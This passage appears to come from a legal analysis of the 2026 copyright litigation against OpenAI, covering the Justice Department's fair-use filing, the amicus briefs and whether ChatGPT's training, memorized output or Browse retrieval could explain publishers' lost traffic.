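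The U.S. Justice Department supports OpenAI. In its filing, the U.S. government (2026) warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, so a ruling against fair use would reduce competition. The government also rejects market dilution. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that it would count competition from AI only if the output is substantially similar to protected expression or substitutes for it. The Copyright Office took a broader view in an earlier report, which treated both competing output and potential licensing markets as relevant, but neither opinion binds the judge.

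Of the 52 outside briefs filed by the 30 October deadline, 26 supported the authors and publishers, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 were neutral, according to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 Amicus Briefs* (Albanese, 2026). The Association of American Publishers and other groups argued that fair use should not excuse copying where licensing is practical. If Judge Stein accepts that argument, Britannica's attempt to negotiate with OpenAI becomes more important.

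The evidence for dilution shrank in October, when Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones, Albanese reports. OpenAI had accused the study's author of hiding a funding conflict of interest, which the author denies. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike the study.

Judge Stein had not ruled on summary judgment as of 11 November 2026. The last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow.

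### Training, retrieval and the traffic claim

The traffic claim is weakest against training, because ChatGPT could probably answer most of the same questions without having learned from Britannica's articles. To attribute the lost visits to training, the publishers would need a court to accept the market dilution theory or extend *Ross* to generative AI. They would also have to show that their text made ChatGPT noticeably better at answering the questions their readers ask.

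The law is more favourable to the publishers when ChatGPT's answers contain memorized text, but the losses from those answers are probably small. A long copied passage gives the reader protected expression, so a visit it replaces should count as market harm. But the searches of real conversations found very few such passages from news articles and books. Unless ChatGPT copies encyclopedia entries far more often, these answers can't explain a large fall in traffic. Definitions may be an exception, if ChatGPT often repeats them and copyright protects them.

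Retrieval offers the publishers the most direct link between a copy and a lost visit. When ChatGPT fetches a Britannica article to answer a question, it copies the article just when the reader might otherwise have opened it. OpenAI's records could show which page ChatGPT fetched and whether the user followed a link. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York judge used similar evidence to conclude that a news-monitoring service's excerpts were replacing the original stories. Subscribers had clicked through to those stories less than 1 percent of the time.

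OpenAI answers that Browse takes limited excerpts, combines facts from several pages and links to its sources. It says that in more than 96 percent of the cases where the news publishers allege copying by Browse, it received only a short snippet from Bing and never requested the page. It also argues that publishers gave implied permission if they knew how to block its crawler and chose not to. The judge in *Meltwater* rejected a similar argument, but OpenAI points out that it uses separate crawlers for separate purposes, so a publisher can refuse one and allow another.

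If a retrieved answer gives only facts in new words, *Authors Guild v. Google* favours OpenAI, however many visits Britannica loses. The publishers have a much stronger case when ChatGPT fetches a page and repeats its protected wording or its selection of material, as it allegedly did with the Hamilton-Burr list. That answer could both infringe their copyright and replace a visit to their site.
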